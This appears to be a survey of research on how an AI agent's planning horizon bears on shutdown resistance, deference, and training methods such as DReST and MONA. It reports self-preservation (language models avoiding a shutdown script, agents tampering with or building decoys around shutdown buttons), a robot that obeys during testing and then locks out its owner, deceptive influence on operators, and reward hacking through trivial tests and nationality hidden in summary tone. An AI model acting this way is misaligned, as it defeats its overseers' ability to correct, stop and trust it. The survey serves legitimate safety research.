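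- The robot prefers 10 apples on both days to shutting down. By transitivity, it also prefers 9 and then 12 to picking 10 and shutting down, so it would give up an apple today to be running tomorrow.
- The robot prefers shutting down. By transitivity, it also prefers picking 10 and shutting down to picking 11 and then 8, so it would give up an apple today to bring about its own shutdown.
- The robot is indifferent. Both conclusions then follow.

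The theorem therefore predicts that a patient agent will sometimes make sacrifices to resist or seek shutdown, but not which of the two it will do.

Thornley uses an agent that discovers facts to illustrate how much an agent would give up to prevent shutdown. To be of much use, the agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. If a final step with no discoveries also makes no difference to it, then it prefers finding nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to finding 50 facts at the first and shutting down immediately afterwards. It would therefore give up all 50 facts to prevent the shutdown.

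For a discounting agent, this requires a γ of only about 0.495, an effective horizon of about two steps. The most the agent would give up at the first step is 101γ facts, or about 91 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Because only one later step is at stake, this amount can't exceed 101, however patient the agent is. The robot with the off switch would give up far more because all its future harvests are at stake.

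Thornley concludes that more patient agents are willing to sacrifice more to manipulate the shutdown button. Designers can therefore rely on the required sacrifice to deter manipulation only if it is always more than the agent would accept. Training agents to be impatient is one way to reduce the sacrifice they would accept, though Thornley expects it to make them less useful.

Another option is to train an agent to dislike tampering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts anyone could confirm that this dislike was general enough. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy, mislead its overseers or make copies of itself that ignore the button. The dislike might also be too weak to deter the agent when it could gain unusually much by tampering. A longer horizon makes both problems worse, since a patient agent has more reason to search for methods that its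 training missed and more to gain from using them.

### Goals that training leaves open

Neither Thornley's theorems, which start from an agent's preferences, nor the POWER theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* predict which preferences training will produce. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to address this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that a trained agent has learned some reward function under which everything it did in training was optimal. Usually many reward functions fit. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent that has only seen levels with a coin at the far end may have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end of the level. These two goals lead to different behaviour only when the coin is somewhere else.

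Suppose the agent now enters a state it never visited in training, where it can shut down or carry on. It also never visited any of the states it can reach from there, so training doesn't constrain their rewards. Krakovna and Kramar assume only that no reward is negative and that the agent collects the shutdown reward once.

Suppose a learned reward function makes shutdown optimal, and the robot could instead reach a plot and keep returning to it. If N is the discounted number of visits it could make to that plot, the reward for shutdown must be at least N times the plot's reward. After the two rewards are swapped, the robot can collect the larger reward N times at the plot, or the smaller one once by shutting down. If N is above 1, shutdown is no longer optimal. The swap doesn't affect any state from training, so the new reward function fits the training data as well as the old one did.

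The discount factor matters because N grows without limit as γ approaches 1. If the robot can reach a plot at the next step and stay there, N is 1/(1 − γ), which is above 1 for every γ above 0. If it first reaches the plot at the 11th step, N is above 1 only when γ is above about 0.835. If it first reaches the plot at the 101st step, γ must be above about 0.967.

Each plot that passes this test provides a different swap. With n such plots, and ignoring ties, at least n out of every n + 1 compatible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. If the robot has only those three plots, the guaranteed share is 1/2 at γ = 0.5, 2/3 at γ = 0.9 and 3/4 at γ = 0.99.

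Krakovna and Kramar turn these shares into probabilities by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible reward functions. They call this a simplification and suggest that future work relax it. They also assume a complete break between training and deployment.

Gunter and colleagues instead study small changes to the environment. Suppose every nearly optimal policy reaches shutdown within a certain number of steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, policies that meet a slightly stricter standard for "nearly optimal" exceed that limit by at most one step on average. The agent may still resist for a while before it shuts down, and the result may cover only tiny changes.

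The theorem has an exception that Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". If the new environment contains a state that closely resembles shutdown but isn't permanent, the agent may go there instead of shutting down. How closely the two states resemble each other depends on the horizon. Suppose a robot can either shut down, which is worth 0, or enter a sleep mode with a 1 in 1,000 chance of waking at each step. Once awake, it earns 1 apple per step forever. Sleep is worth about 0.09 at γ = 0.9, 9 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999, so the robot's reason to choose sleep over shutdown grows from almost nothing to a strong one as its horizon lengthens.

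### What a request to stop changes

Thorstad (June 2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that these results don't support the common conclusion that an agent on course to cause an existential catastrophe would be difficult to shut down. Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes whether its assumptions describe such an agent.

In Thornley's First Theorem, the agent decides what to do about the button before anyone has asked it to stop. A request would give it new information, because people who urgently want it to stop probably expect something bad to happen if it continues. An agent that cares about the outcome should then find shutdown more attractive.

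The strength of this effect depends on the horizon and on the kind of loss. Suppose the robot earns 1 apple per step, and takes the owner's request to mean that continuing has a 10% chance of causing a loss. If the loss would happen once and immediately, the robot should stop only if the loss exceeds 1,000 apples at γ = 0.99, or 10,000 at γ = 0.999. If the loss would recur at every step, the robot should stop when the loss exceeds 10 apples per step, whatever γ is.

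A permanent catastrophe is a loss of the second kind, which favours Thorstad's argument. But the argument works only if the catastrophe is a loss under the agent's own goal. For example, if a robot's reward function leaves out the neighbour's greenhouse, a warning about the greenhouse gives the robot no reason to stop.

Thorstad also points out that an agent may care about obeying. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent like this violates Thornley's condition that tampering with the button doesn't matter in itself. Thornley worries that training may not produce a dislike of tampering that is general and strong enough. Thorstad replies that designers would need to train this specific dislike only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. Not always doing what people want is very different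 from caring so little about them.

This reply weakens the case for expecting catastrophe, but a longer horizon can still make an agent less deferential. As with seizing the neighbour's field, a one-off penalty doesn't deter the robot if its horizon is long enough. If the robot loses 100 apples once for disobeying, it still disables its switch when its horizon exceeds 162 steps. A penalty of at least 1 apple at every later step would deter it at any horizon.

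Thorstad makes the same objection to Krakovna and Kramar as to the power-seeking theorems, which is that training can make some reward functions much more likely than others. For example, someone who has learned not to steal will walk away from an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one before. Modern AI systems also learn general features, such as theft and danger, and apply them to new cases. Similarly, an agent that has experienced shutdown requests could learn to honour an unfamiliar one.

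This seems right, but it undermines only the probabilities, not the swap. In the example with three plots, if a goal that favours shutdown were as likely as each of its three swapped versions, the robot would have at most a 25% chance of having learned such a goal. If it were 30 times as likely as each of them, the chance would be 30/33, or about 91%. With 300 swapped versions, the chance would fall to about 9%, unless training also made each of them less likely. Thorstad agrees that the risk could be greater if training includes little experience of shutdown requests, and that adding such experience might help.

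The experiments that Thorstad reviews don't measure the effect of the horizon. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models maths problems to solve, then warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a related experiment, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. The unfinished task was only a few steps long, so even an agent with a short horizon could have a reason to resist.

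### Agents with no preference about when they stop

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) aims to make resisting shutdown suboptimal at every horizon. It trains agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions until shutdown. Such an agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. An agent counts as preferring A to B if it always chooses A, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random.

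POST avoids Thornley's theorems by violating Completeness. A POST robot has no preference between picking 10 apples and then shutting down, and picking 10 apples on each of two days. It still has no preference if the second option improves to 9 apples on the first day and 12 on the second. An agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between the original two options would choose the improved one, and Thornley's proof depends on that step.

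Cullen and colleagues cite a proof by Thornley that POST, together with some further conditions, implies Neutrality. A neutral agent never gives anything up to change the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. Suppose the robot could give up 10 apples to cut its chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step. However long it runs, it will have 10 fewer apples than if it had run equally long without the trade. A neutral robot therefore refuses, whatever its γ. An ordinary robot with γ = 0.99 would gain about 41 apples from the cut, so it would accept the trade.

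A stronger version, Neutrality+, also covers choices that do better at some lengths and worse at others. The agent adds up its expected utility at each possible length without weighting the lengths by their probabilities. Suppose the robot will run for either 3 or 10 steps. Picking by hand yields 3 apples in the short run or 10 in the long run, for a total of 13. Building a cart yields 2 or 16, for a total of 18. The robot builds the cart, so it can still invest in the future. But it would also build the cart if shutdown after 3 steps were 95% likely, even though the expected harvest would then be 3.35 apples by hand and 2.7 with the cart. Designers can give short runs more weight through the utility scale, but they have to choose that scale in advance.

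### Training for neutrality

To train agents this way, Cullen and colleagues use a reward function called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same environment many times without remembering earlier rounds. Its reward for a round is its score divided by the best possible score at the length it chose, multiplied by

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k).

Here i is the number of the round, a is how many times the agent has already chosen that length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run ten times in a row gets 0.59 times the usual reward for choosing it again and 1.69 times for switching. The agent can't remember its choices and so can't alternate on purpose, so its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability, then do as well as possible at that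 length.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* tested the method on simple agents in small grids. Cullen and colleagues extended it to neural networks and tested them on 200 grids not used in training. In each grid, the agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses evenly between two. They measured usefulness by the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose.

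With ordinary rewards, neutrality was 0 and usefulness was 0.67 or 0.64, depending on the training algorithm. With DReST, neutrality was 0.75 or 0.77 and usefulness was 0.74 with both algorithms. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

The October 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* updates its earlier language model results, which were partly driven by the order of the options. It covers four models with between 8 and 20 billion parameters. In training, each model chose when to shut down and how well to do a task. On new tasks, neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88 after DReST, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning. Whichever length they chose, the models still picked the better piece of work almost every time.

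In a harder test, the models could influence when they shut down. In one example, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can spend time on a script that raises the chance of late shutdown to 75% but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximises its score takes the action, but a neutral agent doesn't, because the action lowers the score whether shutdown is early or late. In another version, the action raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table shows how often the models took the action.

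| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Small-gain test, ordinary training | Small-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST moved every model towards neutrality, although its training tasks involved no probabilities. Added randomness alone doesn't explain the change, because it would push the rates towards 50%, and two models fell below 50% on the small-gain test. The models also took the action in at least 95% of cases where it improved the score at one or more lengths and lowered it at none.

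Still, every model paid to influence its shutdown in about two thirds or more of its answers on the main test, whereas a neutral agent would refuse to pay however large the gain. DReST also had a smaller effect when the gain was large. This is a concern for agents with long horizons, because the gain from avoiding shutdown grows with the horizon.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents safer by making them worse at their jobs. A neutral agent reasons like a tax dodger who concludes that keeping the money is better whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, an agent that does as well as possible for each length of run ignores the chance to run longer and achieve more.

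In one of the training tasks, the model can score at most 5 if it shuts down early and 9 if it shuts down late. Choosing each equally often therefore gives an average of at most 7, compared with 9 for always shutting down late. Thorstad points out that the loss in points has no upper limit, because the agent keeps choosing at random however much more it could score by running longer. As a share of the best possible score, the loss is at most half when the agent chooses evenly between two lengths, but it reaches 90% when there are ten lengths and only the longest scores anything.

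Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning. An agent that maximised its expected score would have to prefer longer runs, which is the preference they want to remove. Their higher usefulness scores therefore don't answer Thorstad's objection. They hope that neutral agents will work normally when they can't affect how long they run, and they plan to test this. If they are right, usefulness would be lost only in tasks where the agent decides when to stop, and a designer could avoid much of that loss by setting the length of the run.

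Neutrality can also remove the caution that a long horizon brings, if designers count an accident as a shutdown. Suppose that, in the earlier choice between climbing a tree and using a ladder, climbing has a 5% chance of destroying the robot at each time step and the ladder has a 1% chance. An ordinary robot uses the ladder when γ is above about 0.971. But for a run of any length, climbing yields twice as many apples, so a neutral robot climbs at every γ. Designers could avoid this by measuring each run's length up to when the owner shuts the robot down. A robot that breaks early would then count as one that keeps running but picks nothing, so it would again have a reason to avoid falling.

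## When does a longer horizon favour asking for help?

Asking for help usually loses an agent a fixed amount of reward, while the mistake it prevents may lose the agent all its future reward. The longer the agent's horizon, the more future reward it has to lose. A long horizon can therefore lead a robot to seek its owner's advice, even though it can also lead a robot to resist shutdown.

### The price of advice

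Suppose the orchard robot earns 1 apple per step and has to turn an unmarked valve one way or the other. If it guesses, it has a 10% chance of flooding the orchard and earning nothing from that step on. The owner knows which way is safe, but asking reduces the robot's earnings by 5 apples. Guessing loses 0.1/(1 − γ) apples on average, so asking is optimal when the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), exceeds 50 steps, which means γ is above 0.98.

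| γ | Effective horizon, in steps | Expected loss from guessing | Price of advice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 5 | guess |
| 0.98 | 50 | 5 | 5 | tie |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 5 | ask |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 100 | 5 | ask |

The horizon matters because the loss is permanent. If a wrong turn only spilled 20 apples, the robot would lose 2 on average by guessing, so it would not give up 5 to avoid that risk at any horizon. As with the neighbour's greenhouse, the loss must also count under the robot's own reward function.

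Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on how the owner responds. If the owner is wrong 4% of the time, asking reduces the risk by 6 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only when the horizon exceeds 83 steps. If the owner is wrong 10% of the time or more, asking isn't worthwhile at any horizon. Nor is it worthwhile if there is a 12% chance that the owner responds by scrapping the robot, because asking then endangers the robot's future more than guessing does.

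In this example, asking one question protects every later step. If a new valve appeared at every step, asking about each one would use 5 apples per step, which is more than the agent harvests. Over a long run, the agent can keep asking for help only if it can apply old answers to new decisions.

### Delegating to avoid traps

An agent that learns by trying everything itself eventually faces destruction or incapacitation. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) instead lets the learner hand individual decisions to an adviser. Two environments show why the learner needs some outside knowledge. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 per step and action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. A learner that can't tell the environments apart does badly in at least one of them.

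Kosoy's learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. It regularly draws one at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows the policy that would be best under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would sometimes take that action in that state under every hypothesis still on the list. If not, it delegates the decision to the adviser, observes the adviser's choice and updates its beliefs.

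In every state, the adviser must avoid actions that lower the best attainable long-run average reward, and must take a Blackwell optimal action with at least some minimum probability. A mediocre adviser can meet these conditions. If every action is safe, even an adviser that chooses at random meets them, and the learner can end up doing far better than its adviser.

An adviser who sometimes wrecked the irrigation system for a million steps could also qualify, because temporary losses don't affect the long-run average. But the learner gains some protection against harms that its reward function omits. As long as the true hypothesis stays on the list, the learner takes only actions that the adviser would sometimes take in the same state. For example, the robot won't shake the trees beside the greenhouse if the owner never does.

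Kosoy bounds the learner's regret, which is how far its expected reward falls short of the best policy's. Total regret grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), where H is the effective horizon, and with high probability the number of delegations grows at most in proportion to H^(1/4). Lengthening the horizon from 10,000 steps to 100 million therefore raises the limit on delegations only tenfold. The limit on regret rises a thousandfold, but the largest possible total reward rises ten-thousandfold.

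The guarantee applies only when the horizon exceeds the Blackwell threshold of every hypothesis. If one hypothesis is the shortcut past the transformer, the horizon must be over a million steps. The bound's constants are also large. With ten hypotheses, two actions and an adviser who takes a best action 10% of the time, the regret bound is uninformative for horizons below about 28 million steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1. Designers must also tune the algorithm to a particular γ in advance.

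### Asking in unfamiliar situations

An agent in the real world may never see exactly the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, such an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof uses many small risks. Suppose an agent faces a million situations spread evenly over 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, averaging 1 in 40,000. With 1,000 questions, the agent learns about at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest and makes about 450,000 mistakes, which leaves it about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

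The outlook is better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and if an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help both tend to zero as the run gets longer.

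*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to earning reward in MDPs with irreversible transitions. Rewards are undiscounted, so the horizon is the length of the run, T. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but it asks the mentor for help when its situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it now plans to take. If a single number describes each situation, the cutoff is 1/√T, which is 0.01 for a run of 10,000 steps and 0.001 for a million. An agent built for a longer run therefore asks for help at smaller distances from those earlier situations.

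If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps in the run. Making the run 10,000 times longer multiplies that limit by 1,000 when n is 1 and by about 6,600 when n is 10. When n is 10, the limit as a share of all steps therefore falls by only about a third.

The mentor can be imperfect, but the guarantee is then weaker than Kosoy's, because it compares the agent with the mentor rather than with the best policy. If the mentor would eventually drive into a ravine, the agent may too. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which resembles the unsolved problem of reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Learning When Not to Learn* adds that mentors can be too expensive to provide at scale. Its alternative is to do nothing when unsure, but if every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way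 to discover which actions help.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give the agent a reason to distrust novelty. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall to a large negative number, −L. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. If its predicted value, scaled to a reward per step, falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. The expected number of steps on which this happens is at most

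L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where w is the weight the agent initially gives to the true environment. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the run, but it grows in proportion to the effective horizon.

Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them, and each takeover lasts for a time proportional to the effective horizon. On the schedule in Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem, these takeovers fill about 19% of the time around the millionth step when γ = 0.9, 70% when γ = 0.99 and 96% when γ = 0.999. The share tends to zero over time for every γ.

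If L is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes an event of a given simple kind before a mentor has caused one. A mentor therefore has to avoid catastrophes but need not recognise every action that would lead to one. However, the agent also avoids beneficial novelty. It cannot be computed exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor without the override.

### Why an uncertain robot leaves its switch on

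In these designs, a rule makes the agent ask, whether or not asking is optimal under its own beliefs and rewards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead studies when a robot would choose to defer. The robot is designed to satisfy its owner's preferences but is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the owner decide whether to switch the robot off.

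Suppose the robot could cut down a hedge. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the owner would gain 1 apple per step from then on, and a 20% chance that the owner would lose 2 apples per step. Cutting without asking is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 apples per step on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to an owner who always decides correctly, the owner stops it in the bad case, so deferring is worth 0.8.

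In the original game, the robot loses nothing by deferring. If it would lose 5 apples by deferring, it defers when its effective horizon exceeds 12.5 steps. If there is only a 1% chance that the owner would dislike the cut, deferring gains 0.02 apples per step, so the robot defers only when its effective horizon exceeds 250 steps. If the robot is certain the owner wouldn't dislike the cut, deferring gains nothing at any horizon.

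If the owner gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, deferring is still better with 20% doubt (0.68 per step against 0.4) but worse with 1% doubt (0.889 against 0.97). The two options tie at about 5.3% doubt. Below that level, a longer horizon increases what the robot gains by bypassing the owner.

A robot is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But a robot can be wrongly certain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a trade-off for designers, in which too much certainty weakens the robot's incentive to defer to an irrational human and too much uncertainty makes the robot too inefficient to be useful.

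*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a robot stays under the supervision of an imperfectly rational human only if it models its uncertainty about what that human wants, rather than relying on a single best estimate. The paper also shows that people who must choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to the robot, since they may choose differently each time.

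### When the robot and the human know different things

Even a perfectly rational human may lack information that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern type. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it pays 0:

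| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should approve only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the human can infer from a request that the code is modern, and the average payoff rises to 7/4. Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions, the assistant asks less often when the human knows the full version number than when the human knows only its first digit.

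If the assistant could report the type of code, the human could make every decision, and the average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues model a single decision, but if the same problem came up at every step, a reporting system that reduced the total payoff by 5 to build would be worth building at any horizon above 20 steps. A long horizon can therefore restore deference by making full communication worthwhile. Partial communication is less dependable, since a limited set of messages can make the assistant defer less.

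### Deferring to learn and accepting correction

The robot in the off-switch game defers because it can learn from the owner's decision. That reason disappears as it learns. In the hedge example, if the owner is wrong 10% of the time, one approval lowers the robot's doubt from 20% to about 2.7%, which is low enough for it to cut the next such hedge without asking. Three approvals during a trial period lower it to about 0.03%. If the owner then objects, the robot's doubt rises only to 0.3%, so it treats the objection as a mistake.

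That inference is correct if the robot's hypotheses include the truth. But the owner's tastes may have changed, or the robot may never have considered that the hedge shelters the neighbour's greenhouse. In either case, the robot very confidently overrides a justified objection. A longer horizon gives the robot more reason to ask early, because it can use the answer for longer, but doesn't give it a reason to obey once it thinks it has nothing left to learn. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves the repeated version of the game to future work.

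Kosoy, like Plaut and colleagues, wants learners to become self-sufficient, so their results don't give a lasting reason to accept correction. Ebtekar and Cohen's override, by contrast, stays in place, and a mentor who takes over may shut the agent down. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that the agent compares options on obedience first and considers its task only to break ties. No finite reward can then outweigh the instruction, so the length of the horizon no longer matters. However, Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this priority is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

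### Cooperating until the balance of power changes

An agent may also obey because disobeying would currently lose it more than it gains. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a simple model of this. At each step, the owner either maintains the robot or neglects it, and the robot either follows instructions or ignores them. If both cooperate, each gets 3 apples. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

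Now suppose the owner cooperates until the robot first defects, then never cooperates again. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ) to the robot. Defecting is worth 5 now and 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when γ is 0.5 or more, because a patient robot gives more weight to the punishment.

This changes if the robot comes to need the owner less, perhaps by learning to repair itself. If it can earn p per step after cooperation breaks down, the threshold becomes 2/(5 − p).

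| Robot's reward per step after a breakdown | Lowest γ that sustains cooperation | Effective horizon, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 2.9 | 0.952 | 21 |
| 3 or more | none | none |

If both sides know when p will reach 3, cooperation can break down before then. At the last step before the change, the robot has no future cooperation to protect, so it defects. The owner expects this, which removes the reason to cooperate at the step before, and so on back to the start. If the date is uncertain, cooperation can last until the change arrives. A probability q of the change after each step acts as extra discounting, so the robot cooperates if γ(1 − q) is at least 0.5. With γ = 0.99, it cooperates even when q is 40%.

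A longer horizon can also lead a robot to obey at first and defect later. Suppose the robot earns 1 apple per step by obeying. It can steal 10 apples at any time, but the owner then scraps it. After 50 steps, the owner will trust it with the keys. It could then give up 40 apples to lock the owner out and earn 3 apples per step, starting at once. Obeying is worth more than stealing when the effective horizon exceeds 10 steps. Locking the owner out gains 2 extra apples per step, which makes up for the 40 when the horizon exceeds 20 steps.

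| γ | First 50 steps | Once it has the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | steals, and the owner scraps it | — |
| 0.9 to 0.95 | obeys | obeys |
| Above 0.95 | obeys | locks the owner out |

A tester who watched the first 50 steps would catch only the impatient robots. The others would all behave perfectly, including those that will lock the owner out. A longer trial wouldn't distinguish those robots from the ones that won't, because a robot's choice when it receives the keys doesn't depend on how long it has waited. A robot with γ = 0.96 that obeys for 50 steps before locking the owner out would also obey for 5,000.

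## Can designers make an agent safer by shortening its horizon?

Shortening an agent's horizon makes it safer when its harmful plans take longer to produce reward than its useful ones. A short horizon doesn't prevent harm that produces reward immediately, and a system trained on short-term reward may still acquire longer-term goals. Some designs therefore combine a short horizon with another safeguard, such as a sealed room or an overseer who judges the likely long-term effects of each action.

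### Picking a discount factor

Thornley showed that more patient agents sacrifice more to control their shutdown button, so a designer might try training agents to be impatient. The earlier orchard example, with a 1% chance of shutdown after each step, shows when this can work. A robot that picks by hand gives up 10 apples to disable its off switch if γ is above about 0.973. A robot with a cart earns twice as much, so it has more to lose and disables the switch if γ is above about 0.961. But building the cart is worthwhile at any γ above about 0.714, even with the risk of shutdown. A designer who chooses γ = 0.9 therefore gets a robot that builds the cart and leaves the switch alone.

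Suppose the cart takes 50 steps to build instead of two. If the switch stays on, building is worthwhile only when γ is above about 0.996, and a robot that patient would disable the switch. No discount factor produces a robot that both builds this cart and leaves its switch alone. This loss of usefulness also matters for safety because, as Thornley notes, if the only agents that reliably shut down are useless, developers may choose to build useful agents that don't reliably shut down.

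Discounting also sets no firm limit on how far ahead an agent plans. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 0.003% of its weight, but a million apples at that step would still be worth about 27 apples now. A large enough reward can therefore justify a long scheme even if the agent discounts heavily. A hard cutoff, after which rewards count for nothing, avoids this.

### An agent that works one episode at a time

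*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a hard cutoff with a physical barrier. Its design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. It chooses its actions to maximise total reward in the current episode only. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining steps give a reward of 0.

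BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the operator opens the door to leave, and by then it has already received all the reward it was trying to maximise. Power outside the room therefore can't help it get more of that reward, however intelligent it is. Lengthening the episode doesn't change this, because the door still opens only after the episode's last reward.

The argument assumes that BoMAI has a correct model of its situation, which it has to learn from experience. It might instead learn a model in which its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, even after the episode ends. As long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits its experience as well as the true one. Under this model, BoMAI could have a reason to persuade the operator to leave and arrange for someone to change that number.

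Cohen and colleagues address this by making BoMAI initially favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. If each extra memory cell halves a model's initial weight, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of its weight. If, as they assume, tracking the outside world during an episode takes more memory than tracking the room alone, the probability that BoMAI eventually stops using the dangerous kind of model approaches 1 as the memory penalty increases.

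The guarantee doesn't cover the period before BoMAI has learned enough. The algorithm also requires far too much computation to run, since it has to consider models of the entire world. And BoMAI still has an incentive to influence the operator, because a convincing wrong answer earns as much reward as a correct one. Cohen and colleagues consider this deception a manageable failure. They suggest operators use later episodes to ask for the best arguments against an earlier answer.

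### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a method that Google DeepMind researchers tested on language models. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want.

Training treats each action separately:

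- The agent acts, and the environment may give an immediate reward, r_I.
- An overseer estimates how much the action improves the agent's future prospects, without observing what actually happens next. This estimate is the approval reward, r_A.
- The training algorithm reinforces the action according to r_I + r_A. Rewards from later steps have no effect on it.

The agent's own discount factor is therefore 0, and any foresight comes from the overseer. Suppose the orchard's owner counts apples with a camera, and the robot can spend one step tilting the camera so that it counts every apple twice. Tilting earns 0 now and 2 per step afterwards, while picking without tilting earns 1 per step, so an ordinary robot tilts the camera if γ is above 0.5. With MONA, the owner sees no use in tilting the camera and doesn't approve it, so tilting scores 0, picking scores 1, and the robot picks apples.

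The owner only has to withhold approval from actions with no apparent use, and doesn't need to recognise the trick. The robot can still make useful investments. For example, if the owner thinks starting a cart is worth 3 apples, building scores 3 and the robot builds.

### Tests of MONA

Two of the three test environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, and the program's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed. An AI judge rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not thorough. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged.

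MONA used the same rewards but didn't let the program's score influence how the model wrote tests. The resulting model earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on thorough, unseen tests.

In the loan task, the model summarised an application and then decided whether to accept it, using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.4.

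The ordinary model scored higher than that by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, which were more negative about English applicants than about otherwise identical Welsh ones. The MONA model scored about 0.4. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not.

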